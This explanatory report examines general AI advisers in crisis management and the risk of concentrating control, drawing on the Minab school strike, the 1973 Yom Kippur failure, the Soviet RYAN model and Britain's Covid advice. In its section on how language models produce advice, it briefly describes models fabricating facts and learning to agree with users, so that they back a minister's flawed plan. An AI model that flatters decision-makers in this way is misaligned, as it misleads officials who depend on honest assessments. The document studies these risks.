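# AI advisers in crisis management and the risk of concentrated control

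## What is a crisis, and what would a general AI adviser do in one?

Crisis management is the effort to limit the harm from an urgent threat, such as a flood, an epidemic, a cyberattack or a military confrontation. Governments, armed forces and emergency services do most of this work, and they have long relied on advisers such as meteorologists, epidemiologists, intelligence analysts and lawyers. Some advice now comes from AI advisers, which are AI systems that give assessments or recommendations to people with the power to decide. Many do a single job, such as forecasting floods, but a general AI adviser would cover every aspect of a crisis. Governments have begun to take an interest in such broad advice. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a Cabinet AI Advisor.

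A general AI adviser could help people who have hours to make decisions that would normally take months. It could also put a great deal of influence in one place when officials have the least time to check it. Judging either claim requires a fairly exact idea of what a crisis is, what work it involves and what the adviser would contribute.

### Threat, urgency and uncertainty

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) starts from a three-part definition of a crisis that dates back to 1989. A community faces a serious threat to its basic structures or values, such as its safety, its health or the rule of law. The threat is urgent, and the people who must act now are deeply uncertain about what is happening, what comes next and what any given response would do.

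A situation that lacks one of these parts is something other than a crisis. Experts may warn about future pension deficits for years without anyone feeling a crisis, because nobody has to act this week. Without deep uncertainty, the situation is an emergency. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises by how regularly they occur. Emergencies recur often enough for professionals to prepare a response to each type. A warehouse fire is usually an emergency, while the first weeks of COVID-19 were a crisis. Many events fall in between. A hurricane, for example, can follow a familiar pattern and still differ in important details.

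The distinction between an emergency and a crisis matters for AI because systems that learn from past records do best, according to SAPEA, on hazards that recur often and in similar conditions. Crises are by definition rare. The uncertainty that turns an emergency into a crisis comes partly from a shortage of precedents, which also means a shortage of training data. There has been some progress on this problem, for instance in predicting rare tropical cyclones.

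A crisis is also partly a matter of perception. People disagree about whether a threat exists, how urgent it is and what to do about it. Boin and colleagues observe that politicians, media and interest groups work to create a sense of crisis or to defuse one, depending on what they want. An AI system that helps officials decide whether they are facing a crisis is therefore already part of a political argument.

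### The work of managing a crisis

The chapter *Managing Crises* (Boin, 't Hart and colleagues, 2016) divides crisis management into five tasks. *The Crisis Approach* lists seven because it treats early detection and coordination as separate tasks.

Sense making means working out what is going on. Early reports are incomplete and contradictory, and a wrong first picture can do damage. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread a warning signal and gave the correct response for a different problem. When matters got worse, they were baffled and repeated the response. The first picture also determines who treats the crisis as theirs to handle. *Crisis management in government* (Kuipers, 2022) describes how Sweden's foreign ministry was slow to grasp the scale of the 2004 tsunami and how much of the work of finding Swedish tourists in Thailand and bringing them home fell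 to the ministry. A general AI adviser would combine satellite images, sensor readings, field reports and social media posts into one account of events.

Someone then has to decide what to do and get others to act together. Leaders ration scarce resources and sometimes take steps that ordinary government seldom requires, such as deploying the military or restricting civil liberties. Many of the pivotal decisions come from a network of agencies, companies and local groups, which often have no common superior and may never have worked together. Orders from the top can backfire in such a network, though central officials need to step in when its members clash or local capacity runs out. An AI adviser could propose evacuation routes, sites for field hospitals or a division of labour among agencies. Whether it advised only central officials or the whole network might matter as much as the quality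 of its proposals.

Researchers call explaining the crisis to the public "meaning making". Leaders compete with other people's accounts of events, and they often lack correct information when the public first wants it. An AI adviser might draft their statements, translate alerts and answer citizens' questions through a chatbot.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. In a democracy, parliaments, inquiries and sometimes courts investigate who did what once the worst of a crisis is over. These investigations can turn into blame games, in which the search for a culprit distracts from the wider causes. A log of what an AI adviser recommended, and when, would at least give investigators some evidence.

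Organisations are poor at learning from crises, which Boin and colleagues count among the most underdeveloped aspects of crisis management. One reason is that leaders have a stake in which lessons prevail. If an inquiry concludes that the government should have seen the disaster coming, existing policies come into question. An AI system could turn past events into training exercises, but people would still argue over what those events meant.

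### Three kinds of question

The uncertainty in a crisis involves several kinds of questions. Technical questions are about physical events, such as how high a river will rise or how fast a virus will spread. Psychological questions are about how people will behave under stress, including both the public and the decision-makers. Strategic questions are about how other actors, such as a rival government or a criminal group, will respond to the decision-makers' actions.

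The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 raised technical, strategic and psychological questions within days. Interpreting the photographs of Soviet missile installations under construction in Cuba was a technical task. President John F. Kennedy's advisers proposed an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade, and the strategic merits of each depended on how Moscow would respond. The psychological question was how well a small group of people could think under that much pressure, and research gives some grounds for worry. Well-trained operators in a crisis tend to match the situation to one they remember and do what fitted then, which is fast but goes wrong when the resemblance is false. Boin and colleagues report from social psychology that groups do not necessarily make up for the failings of a stressed individual.

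Some of the answers are easier to check than others. A forecast of the river's height can be compared with the actual height within days. SAPEA points out that there is no such ground truth for questions about human behaviour or a community's vulnerability, and that the choice of method can decide the result. In its example, researchers in Burkina Faso used two methods to rank communes by social vulnerability from the same datasets. Many of the communes ranked most vulnerable by one method were ranked least vulnerable by the other. Strategic predictions are probably harder still, because the other side may change course in response to one's actions.

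Integrated advice works out technical, psychological and strategic questions together. A system that gave such advice would mix claims that events will soon test with claims that nobody can test in time, and quite possibly state both with the same confidence.

### From forecasting tool to acting system

AI can enter crisis work at very different depths. In a river flood, the steps look like this:

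| Step | What the system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tool | Predicts water levels at given points | Interpret the forecast, combine it with everything else they know, decide |
| Assistant | Condenses reports, images and calls into a summary | Judge what the summary means, decide |
| Adviser | Recommends which districts to evacuate first | Accept, change or reject the recommendation |
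| Acting system | Sends the evacuation alerts or opens the floodgates | Supervise, and intervene if they notice a fault in time |

A forecasting tool is narrow, and one that works well in one river basin may fail in the next, where the hydrology and sensors differ. The assistant and the adviser are usually built on general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines this as AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The same system can summarise reports about a flood or a cyberattack. To turn it into an acting system, or AI agent, developers give it a goal and connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and other software.

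The distinction between assistant and adviser is less sharp than it appears in the table. A summary that omits the reports from one district has much the same effect as a recommendation to look elsewhere, but it isn't labelled as one.

Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level one for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later distinguished types of automation as well as levels. A machine may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and may do each to a different degree. They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This applies to advice too, since an official who reviews recommendations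 all day does a different job from one who writes them.

Newer scales for AI agents use the same words for different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the role of the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A "consultant" here is a user who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets this scale beside another with nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the AI is the consultant and plays a substantive part only when a person calls on it. An AI adviser is a consultant in the sense that it gives advice and a person decides. It has no formal authority, meaning the recognised right to decide, but it may acquire real authority, meaning actual influence over decisions.

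### How a language model produces advice

A general AI adviser would most likely run on a large language model. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text until it reproduces the patterns in that text, then refine it, partly with human ratings, to give answers that people find useful. When asked for advice, the model composes a reply piece by piece from patterns that fit the question, and a false sentence can fit those patterns just as well as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that testing makes this problem worse, because most tests award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

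For example, the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also derive a rough lower bound on error for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

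Later refinement reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on programming requests and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024. This is a narrow kind of fabrication, and the rate for crisis advice could be higher or lower. But a programmer who tries to install a non-existent package will often discover the error at once, while emergency staff might not discover that a shelter's capacity figure was invented until buses of evacuees arrive.

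Training on human ratings can introduce a different weakness, a tendency to agree with the user. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its survey of explanations, and a model can learn this preference from their ratings. An adviser with this tendency may support a minister's existing plan even if it is flawed.

### Three forms of concentration

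Concentration of control means that influence over decisions gathers in one system, or in whoever runs it. It takes three forms, which do not always occur together.

One channel of information means that officials learn about the crisis by a single route. This can happen without AI. Kuipers mentions a power outage in Amsterdam that temporarily disabled the city's switchboard for emergency calls. An assistant that condenses every incoming report into one briefing creates a similar dependence in the crisis room, but an omission from the briefing is harder to notice than a dead switchboard.

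One source of judgement means that every assessment comes from the same model, which may not be obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that one company may build its chatbot on another company's AI system. A fire service and a health ministry with different suppliers may therefore be consulting the same model without knowing it.

When a system has one owner or operator, a single company, agency or government can alter it, restrict it or switch it off. High costs encourage concentrated ownership, since developing a leading system from scratch now takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", spreads ownership by giving less wealthy developers a cheap route to capable models. It may do much less to diversify the models' judgement, because the student imitates the teacher's answers.

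A ministry that ran five unrelated models on its own computers would have several sources of judgement, all controlled by one operator. If twenty agencies each ran their own copy of the same downloadable model, they would all rely on one source of judgement. No single operator could switch off every copy, but any flaw in the original would be in all of them.

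## Does crisis management need advice that joins technology, psychology and strategy?

In an invented example, an attacker has damaged a dam above a city, and engineers expect it to hold for about 30 hours. They count 100,000 people in the flood zone. The roads out can carry 5,000 an hour, so the engineers calculate that an evacuation will take 20 hours, leaving about ten to spare.

Behavioural advisers expect 30,000 residents to stay at home instead of leaving as planned, and 40,000 people from outside the flood zone to drive away out of fear. That puts 110,000 people on the roads. The evacuation then takes 22 hours and leaves 30,000 people below the dam. Strategists expect the attacker to close half the roads, which raises the time to 44 hours.

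| Whose advice officials use | People on the roads | Capacity per hour | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 hours |
| Engineers and behavioural advisers | 110,000 | 5,000 | 22 hours |
| Engineers and strategists | 100,000 | 2,500 | 40 hours |
| All of them | 110,000 | 2,500 | 44 hours |
| All of them, if people outside the zone stay at home | 70,000 | 2,500 | 28 hours |

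An official who hears from only one group of advisers gets a misleading answer. Combining the advice also changes what the official should do. Persuading the 40,000 people outside the zone to stay put saves eight hours if every road is open, and sixteen if the attacker closes half of them. In the second case, it brings the evacuation down to 28 hours, just inside the deadline. The engineers' figures alone give no reason to make this appeal, and the behavioural advisers' figures alone make it look useful but unnecessary.

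In this example, the advice was easy to combine. The three groups only had to exchange a few numbers, which a clerk could have put together with a calculator. Anyone arguing for a general AI adviser has to show that crises require advice that is harder to combine.

### The case for integration

The best-known evidence that scattered knowledge can be fatal comes from the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get the two men onto a government watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. A month later, FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested a suspicious flight student without having seen the warning.

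These agencies were all working on the same kind of question, so the case offers little evidence about joining technology to psychology. The commissioners' remedies are more useful here. They wanted each agency to keep its own databases but let the others search them. They also proposed a national centre where analysts from several agencies would assess terrorist threats together and plan joint operations.

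European officials took up the subject because of crises that spread from one sector to another. The European Commission's civil-protection department asked for scientific advice on strategic crisis management, which the Commission's advisers delivered in 2022, and later asked about AI. SAPEA wrote its review in response to that second request. Its working group argues that floods, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine can hit several sectors at once and cause further failures. When a flood cuts the power to a hospital, for example, engineers, doctors and police each need to know what the others are about to do.

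The person who has to weigh the answers against one another may also have little preparation. Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, describes how decisions in a large American health emergency move from experts to elected officials such as state governors. This happens partly because the governor will take the political blame, and partly because the governor may be the only one with the legal power to suspend a regulation or move funds. Such officials often have no formal training in public health or crisis response. They must also balance health against the economy, as British ministers had to during Covid-19.

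Campbell's remedy begins with a procedure: leaders should state their goals, decide which principles to uphold, and then compare the likely consequences of each option and check that it is feasible. Few governments prepare such a process in advance, and it is very hard to improvise. Campbell thinks AI could help by gathering data and working through the trade-offs, but no trial yet shows that leaders decide better with such help.

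Campbell gives a good example of a technical answer that went wrong because it didn't take people into account. The developers of a commercial algorithm for predicting health risks used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. But the American health system spends less on Black patients, who are also less likely to seek and obtain care, so the algorithm was biased against them. More computing power would not have helped, because someone needed to know how people come to see a doctor or fail to.

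That supports combining different kinds of knowledge, but it gives less support to having AI do it. SAPEA concludes that AI is not yet well suited to new situations or to moral choices and trade-offs, which are much of what a governor would want integrated advice for.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, by the CNN journalist Cohen. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, but within a week the military's initial assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. As of late November,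 the Pentagon had not published its findings, so the public account comes from journalists and mostly unnamed officials.

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

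This part of the story resembles the failures before 9/11 and supports the case for integration. One analyst had seen the change, but the commanders who approved the target never heard about it, and a working link between two databases might have saved the school.

Later reporting complicates this lesson. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN, says that the platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence. Two of Cohen's sources say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". 袁's Xinhua report, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets as the war approached. Analysts used the time they had to update entries on missile launchers and aircraft, while many lower-priority sites kept their old entries, some of them a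 decade out of date.

So the commanders did have a warning, but it was a weak one, because an alert that applies to a great many entries is easy to dismiss. A note that one particular building was now a school would have been much harder to ignore. Better information sharing might therefore have prevented the strike, even though it would not have given anyone more time to read the note.

How much AI contributed to the Minab strike remains unsettled. Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting platform, had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted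 Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article reports that Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision.

Old data was a problem before Maven, so a mistake of this kind does not require AI. The Decoder notes that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on preventing civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that reliance on outdated imagery was common, and he called the strike a failure of fundamental targeting standards.

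AI did change the pace. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the system's output. Proposing targets faster does not shorten the time needed to check them. If a proper check takes one analyst two hours, a thousand targets need 2,000 hours of work, or 250 eight-hour shifts.

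Feldstein's second objection is to integration itself. When a machine does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, a flaw in its design can easily cause outsized problems. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says from experience that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He adds that an AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

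Some targeting experts draw the opposite conclusion and want more AI, because an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag a suspicious entry for a person to review. Both sides could be right. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. A system built to look for schools might have made the process both safer and faster.

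Feldstein's remarks also contain some support for integrated advice. The military used the targeting systems to find as many valuable targets as possible, but the systems did not address whether more strikes would lead to victory. After a month, strikes had hit 13,000 targets. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list was nearly used up, and Iran was still fighting in November. The military could handle the technical task of finding targets quickly, but it had no good answer to the strategic question of whether hitting them would win the war. But the president and his generals were responsible for that question, and they did not need a new AI system to ask it.

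### What a single picture can hide

Suppose the strategists in the dam example disagree. Half of them expect the attacker to close half the roads, which would make the evacuation take 44 hours, and the rest expect no closures, which would make it take 22. A system that averages these views will use a road capacity of 3,750 people an hour and estimate a little over 29 hours, just inside the deadline, though none of the strategists believes that figure. An official who sees only the average may decide that the plan works, but would probably send police to guard the roads if told about the disagreement.

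A good designer can make the system show the range and the reasons for it. But people in a hurry want a short briefing, and every line about a dispute lengthens the briefing.

The target database had this weakness even without AI. A military needs one official list, because units that work from different lists may interfere with each other. The list described the site in Minab as a naval facility, and the analyst's contrary observation stayed in another tool. Software that compared the two would have exposed the conflict. Combining data can therefore reveal a disagreement or hide it, depending on whether the designers want the system to show conflicts between sources or resolve them.

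People also need enough standing to voice disagreement. In 2025, without being asked by the military command, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and found that, contrary to Trump's claim, they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. Cohen reports that this angered the White House and that the agency's director later lost his job. After the Minab strike, nobody asked the agency for the full review it almost always carries out. One US official said an independent inquiry had taken its place, while one of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control".

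That episode did not involve AI, but it shows the value of a second body with its own analysts who can contradict the first. A ministry that merges its specialists' work into one AI product might keep all the specialists on staff but give them few chances to object.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI advisers weaken specialists in this way. Campbell notes that expert consensus has historically decided which policy options came first, so a system that ranks the options would take over part of the experts' role. In the American military, however, the decline began earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could already barely find people for the work.

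The loss of specialists may matter more once AI advisers are in use, because an AI adviser can only combine information that people or sensors have recorded. In Minab, a human analyst noticed the changes. Software that reads satellite images might also have detected them, since images from December 2025 apparently show people playing in the school's yard. But someone would still have had to order a new review of a low-priority site.

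Money spent on AI is money that a government cannot spend on something else. Campbell lists costs beyond the software licence and hardware, including data management, cybersecurity, dedicated staff and repeated retraining of the models. Earlier digital health projects often had weak effects where organisations lacked the skills, data or management to use them. A government that buys an AI system but underfunds these other needs may get very little benefit from it.

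The alternatives to AI can be quite modest. In Minab, they would have included more analysts, a better-staffed office for civilian protection and a link between two databases. But AI is sometimes the better option. SAPEA finds it effective for early warning and for assessing damage from satellite images, and a service that uses it for such work can move staff to harder questions.

### Information, judgement or coordination

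People who call for integration may want any of three things. The first is shared information, where each adviser can see what the others know. The second is shared judgement, where the advisers work out one assessment together. The third is coordination, where agencies act in compatible ways, whether or not they agree about the situation.

Most of the evidence supports sharing information. It would have helped before 9/11 and in Minab, and Campbell warns that health data scattered across many organisations can arrive late or in incompatible forms when it is needed for a model. None of this requires a single system. The 9/11 commissioners wanted separate databases that every agency could search. SAPEA proposes a European framework for preparing data, and its review stresses that different countries' AI systems must be able to work together, which assumes there will be several.

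Software can't remove some barriers to sharing information. Cohen's sources say that the Pentagon and the command in charge of the war have used classification powers to withhold even basic planning details from other parts of the military. A general AI adviser would face the same restrictions. If it were exempt, whoever controlled access to the adviser would decide who learned what.

Coordination requires even less. In the dam example, broadcasters can urge people outside the zone to stay at home while the police guard the bridges. They need a common plan and a way to hear about changes, but not a shared theory of what the attacker wants.

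The case for something new is stronger with shared judgement, because the answers can depend on one another. Suppose officials announce that the attacker may close some roads. The news frightens another 20,000 people outside the flood zone into leaving, and the evacuation now takes 52 hours. The attacker also hears the announcement and may pick different roads. The estimate of how people will behave now depends on the estimate of what the attacker will do, and vice versa. The advisers therefore have to revise their estimates together each time something changes, rather than exchange figures once. An AI system could redo the calculations in seconds, while a committee might take an hour, which would be too long.

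Even so, the system that redoes the calculations need not be the one that recommends a plan. Engineers, behavioural advisers and strategists could share one model of the roads and debate its inputs. Part of the decision also cannot be calculated. With half the roads closed, moving all 100,000 residents takes 40 hours even if nobody from outside joins them, and the dam will hold for only 30. Someone has to choose between persuading reluctant residents to leave and keeping the roads clear for those who are ready to go. SAPEA considers AI poorly suited to moral trade-offs of this kind.

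A national government can usually find the specialists for such an argument. A small-town mayor at three in the morning may have no behavioural adviser or strategist to call, and then the only alternative to a general AI adviser is no advice. Even a rough suggestion about the people outside the flood zone could save hours. This is probably the best case for a single system, but a mayor with no specialists to consult is also badly placed to notice when the advice is wrong.

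## What do past crises show about relying on one source of advice?

National leaders with large staffs have sometimes depended on one adviser as much as the mayor would. This happened in Israel in 1973, in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and, in a milder form, in Britain during Covid-19. Inquiry reports and declassified documents describe who advised the leaders, who could have objected and what went wrong. These cases can show how reliance on one source fails, but they can't show how often it does, because governments hold inquiries after disasters and seldom when a single adviser turns out to be right.

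### Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), mainly blamed the army's Intelligence Branch for the failure to anticipate it. The branch's research department was the only body in the country that assessed intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received the same assessment.

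The branch reasoned from a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. When the two armies massed at the front lines in unprecedented numbers, analysts concluded that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria was deploying defensively. A day before the attack, they still rated the probability of war as "low" or "lower than low".

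The theory also affected how hard the branch searched for information. Its director, Major-General Eliyahu Ze'ira, had other ways of gathering it that he did not use. He had assured the army that he could always give enough notice of a war for an orderly call-up of reserves. The army relied on this so completely that it had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Ze'ira gave notice at about 4.30 a.m. on the day of the attack and predicted that it would begin at 6 p.m. It began at 2 p.m., about nine and a half hours after his warning.

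No other agency had the analysts to challenge this assessment. But the commissioners found that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had enough data of his own to recommend a partial mobilisation at the start of that week. They called for the removal of Elazar, Ze'ira and the head of research.

The commissioners also wanted more than one body to assess intelligence. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* lists the main changes as research units in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and in the Foreign Ministry, and an intelligence adviser for the prime minister. One commissioner, Yigael Yadin, had wanted to propose something similar for a decade. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, nobody had acted on an earlier report of his, and the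 commission gave him another chance. His diagnosis therefore predated the failure, though it may still have been right.

American officials had drawn the opposite lesson after the Second World War, when they concluded that their intelligence was too scattered and created the CIA to integrate it.

### A Soviet score for the danger of war

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began using a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. The programme was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1990 and that became public in 2015.

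The model contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Its designers reportedly chose factors they believed had been decisive in the Second World War, and about 200 employees kept the data up to date. The model fixed US power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. The experts thought a score of 60 would be safe and 70 would give a comfortable margin, while 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

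The score may have been roughly right. Soviet forces were vulnerable, and the board estimated that after a surprise attack those forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads their war plans required. The weak point was the assumption that the United States might strike once it was far enough ahead. More accurate scores, based on better data about budgets and missiles, could not show whether that assumption was true.

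Soviet intelligence officers also searched for direct signs of an attack. According to the CIA (1997), this collection programme began with an alert in 1981. KGB headquarters sent its station in the United States so many requests for evidence of an imminent attack that the station had to create a large new unit. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that headquarters wanted information such as counts of lit windows in government buildings at night. By his account, officers reported alarming signs that they did not believe in, and these reports alarmed headquarters further.

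Few people could object. Only a handful of Politburo members took part in security discussions, and the KGB had told them that it could not assess the strategic balance without the model. The Soviet Union also had a military intelligence service, but by late 1980 it had reached a similarly dark view of American intentions. Most of the leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected this made a numerical score more credible to them. This may have been an early case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the board could not establish how much the score influenced the Politburo, and it found no sign that military plans depended on it.

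In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw signs of this and did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged that they had made the right decision, though they had acted on instinct and without guidance.

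American analysts then made their own error. In two 1984 assessments, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and treated Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. In March 1984, President Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only putting on a show. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, thinks the answer was "both".

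The Soviet Union held no public inquiry. The American intelligence agencies revised their view in 1988 but put the revision in an annex to a closely held document not written for policymakers.

### Britain and Covid-19

British ministers had far more advisers. More than 350 scientists contributed to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, but its role was to give decision-makers a single source of scientific and technical advice. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, assessed how well this worked.

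SAGE gave its written advice as a consensus statement. The idea came from a review of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, whose author wanted ministers to receive one rounded account of the science. The minutes therefore left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on one of SAGE's subgroups, told the Inquiry that giving ministers a single view leaves them too few options and steers them towards a particular course. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, made the best argument for consensus. He said that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe, and the decision would then rest on one person's view instead of a view that many experts had tested.

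Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance. One participant said it delayed advice by two days at most. But she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and give the reasons for any uncertainty, which SAGE had done only occasionally.

Some of the worst gaps in the advice concerned questions that nobody had asked. The UK government's 2011 pandemic strategy was not updated for almost a decade. It assumed that a pandemic would spread and focused on managing the casualties. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) endorses a suggestion that such documents should carry an expiry date. In early March 2020, modellers were slow to examine lockdowns in detail. One of them, John Edmunds, said it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. The advisers had guessed what ministers would accept, so ministers had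 less information about lockdowns.

SAGE did not cover the economic effects of infection or of lockdowns, and no equivalent group advised on economics. Ministers relied mainly on the Treasury, which had planned only for economic emergencies and had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. In September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing for the chancellor called the likely effects "catastrophic" and advised him to push back. The briefing did not analyse the economic cost of letting infections rise. A month later, Prime Minister Boris Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

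Officials therefore had one main source on the virus and another on the economy, with little to connect them. The Treasury's chief economic adviser said human behaviour was a key driver of economic outcomes, yet the Treasury did not use SAGE's behavioural scientists. She also thought a joint model of health and the economy was unworkable, but other witnesses thought it possible, and Hallett wants the government to try. This case is better evidence for integrated advice than the failures before 9/11, because the missing connection here was between different kinds of knowledge.

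The UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed outside "red teams" to scrutinise plans and advice, according to The Independent's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report calls for ‘radical reform’ in pandemic planning* (2024). The Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also include fewer structures for emergency planning and a single ministerial committee at the top. These proposals are compatible because one committee can hear several advisers. The UK government says it has made significant changes to its crisis structures.

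### Is "groupthink" the right explanation?

*Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2024) reports that the Inquiry found groupthink to be a "systemic flaw" in Britain's pandemic preparations. Dunton explains the word as people in a group thinking about things in the same way. Irving Janis, the psychologist who made the term famous in 1972, used it more narrowly to describe members of a close-knit group who want so much to agree that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents and take silence for agreement. Janis's best-known example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. His remedies included having the leader withhold an opinion at first and having separate groups work on the same problem.

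Later researchers have doubted Janis's explanation. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had raters assess historical accounts of the kinds of decision Janis studied, and reported that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but its closeness did not. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam using newer documents and argued that the presidents' political calculations explained more than their advisers' wish to agree. Janis also picked many of his cases because they ended badly, which makes it easy to find faults in how people reached the decision.

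Different causes need different remedies. Making dissent easier would not have given the Mossad the research staff it lacked in 1973. Woolhouse pointed out that SAGE's minutes could give an impression of groupthink even when the scientists had argued for hours, because the minutes left out the argument.

### How much advisers influence decisions

A statistical study by political scientists suggests that advisers can change what leaders decide. The researchers collected records of 2,685 American foreign policy meetings between 1947 and 1988, which contain the words of 1,134 people.

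The researchers wanted to know how hawkish each person was, meaning how inclined to favour force. They could not infer this from the decisions they were trying to explain, so they used surveys of other foreign policy officials and experts to learn how hawkishness varied with party, military service and other biographical details. They then used a statistical model to estimate a hawkishness score for everyone in the meetings.

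About a third of the presidents' contributions asked for advice. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. The researchers coded 950 decisions about adversaries and gave more weight to advisers who spoke more. With other factors held constant, the most hawkish groups produced over three times as many conflictual decisions as the least hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but this result is weak because it is based on only eight presidents.

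Presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to invite, so the study cannot fully separate the advisers' influence from the reasons they were in the room. The researchers allowed for differences between administrations and for the subject of each meeting, and the pattern held in and out of crises. They did not measure whether the decisions were good. But if an adviser's general outlook affects decisions this much, then in a government with only one adviser, that outlook will affect every decision and the leader will have nothing to compare it with.

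### Multiple advocacy and its conditions

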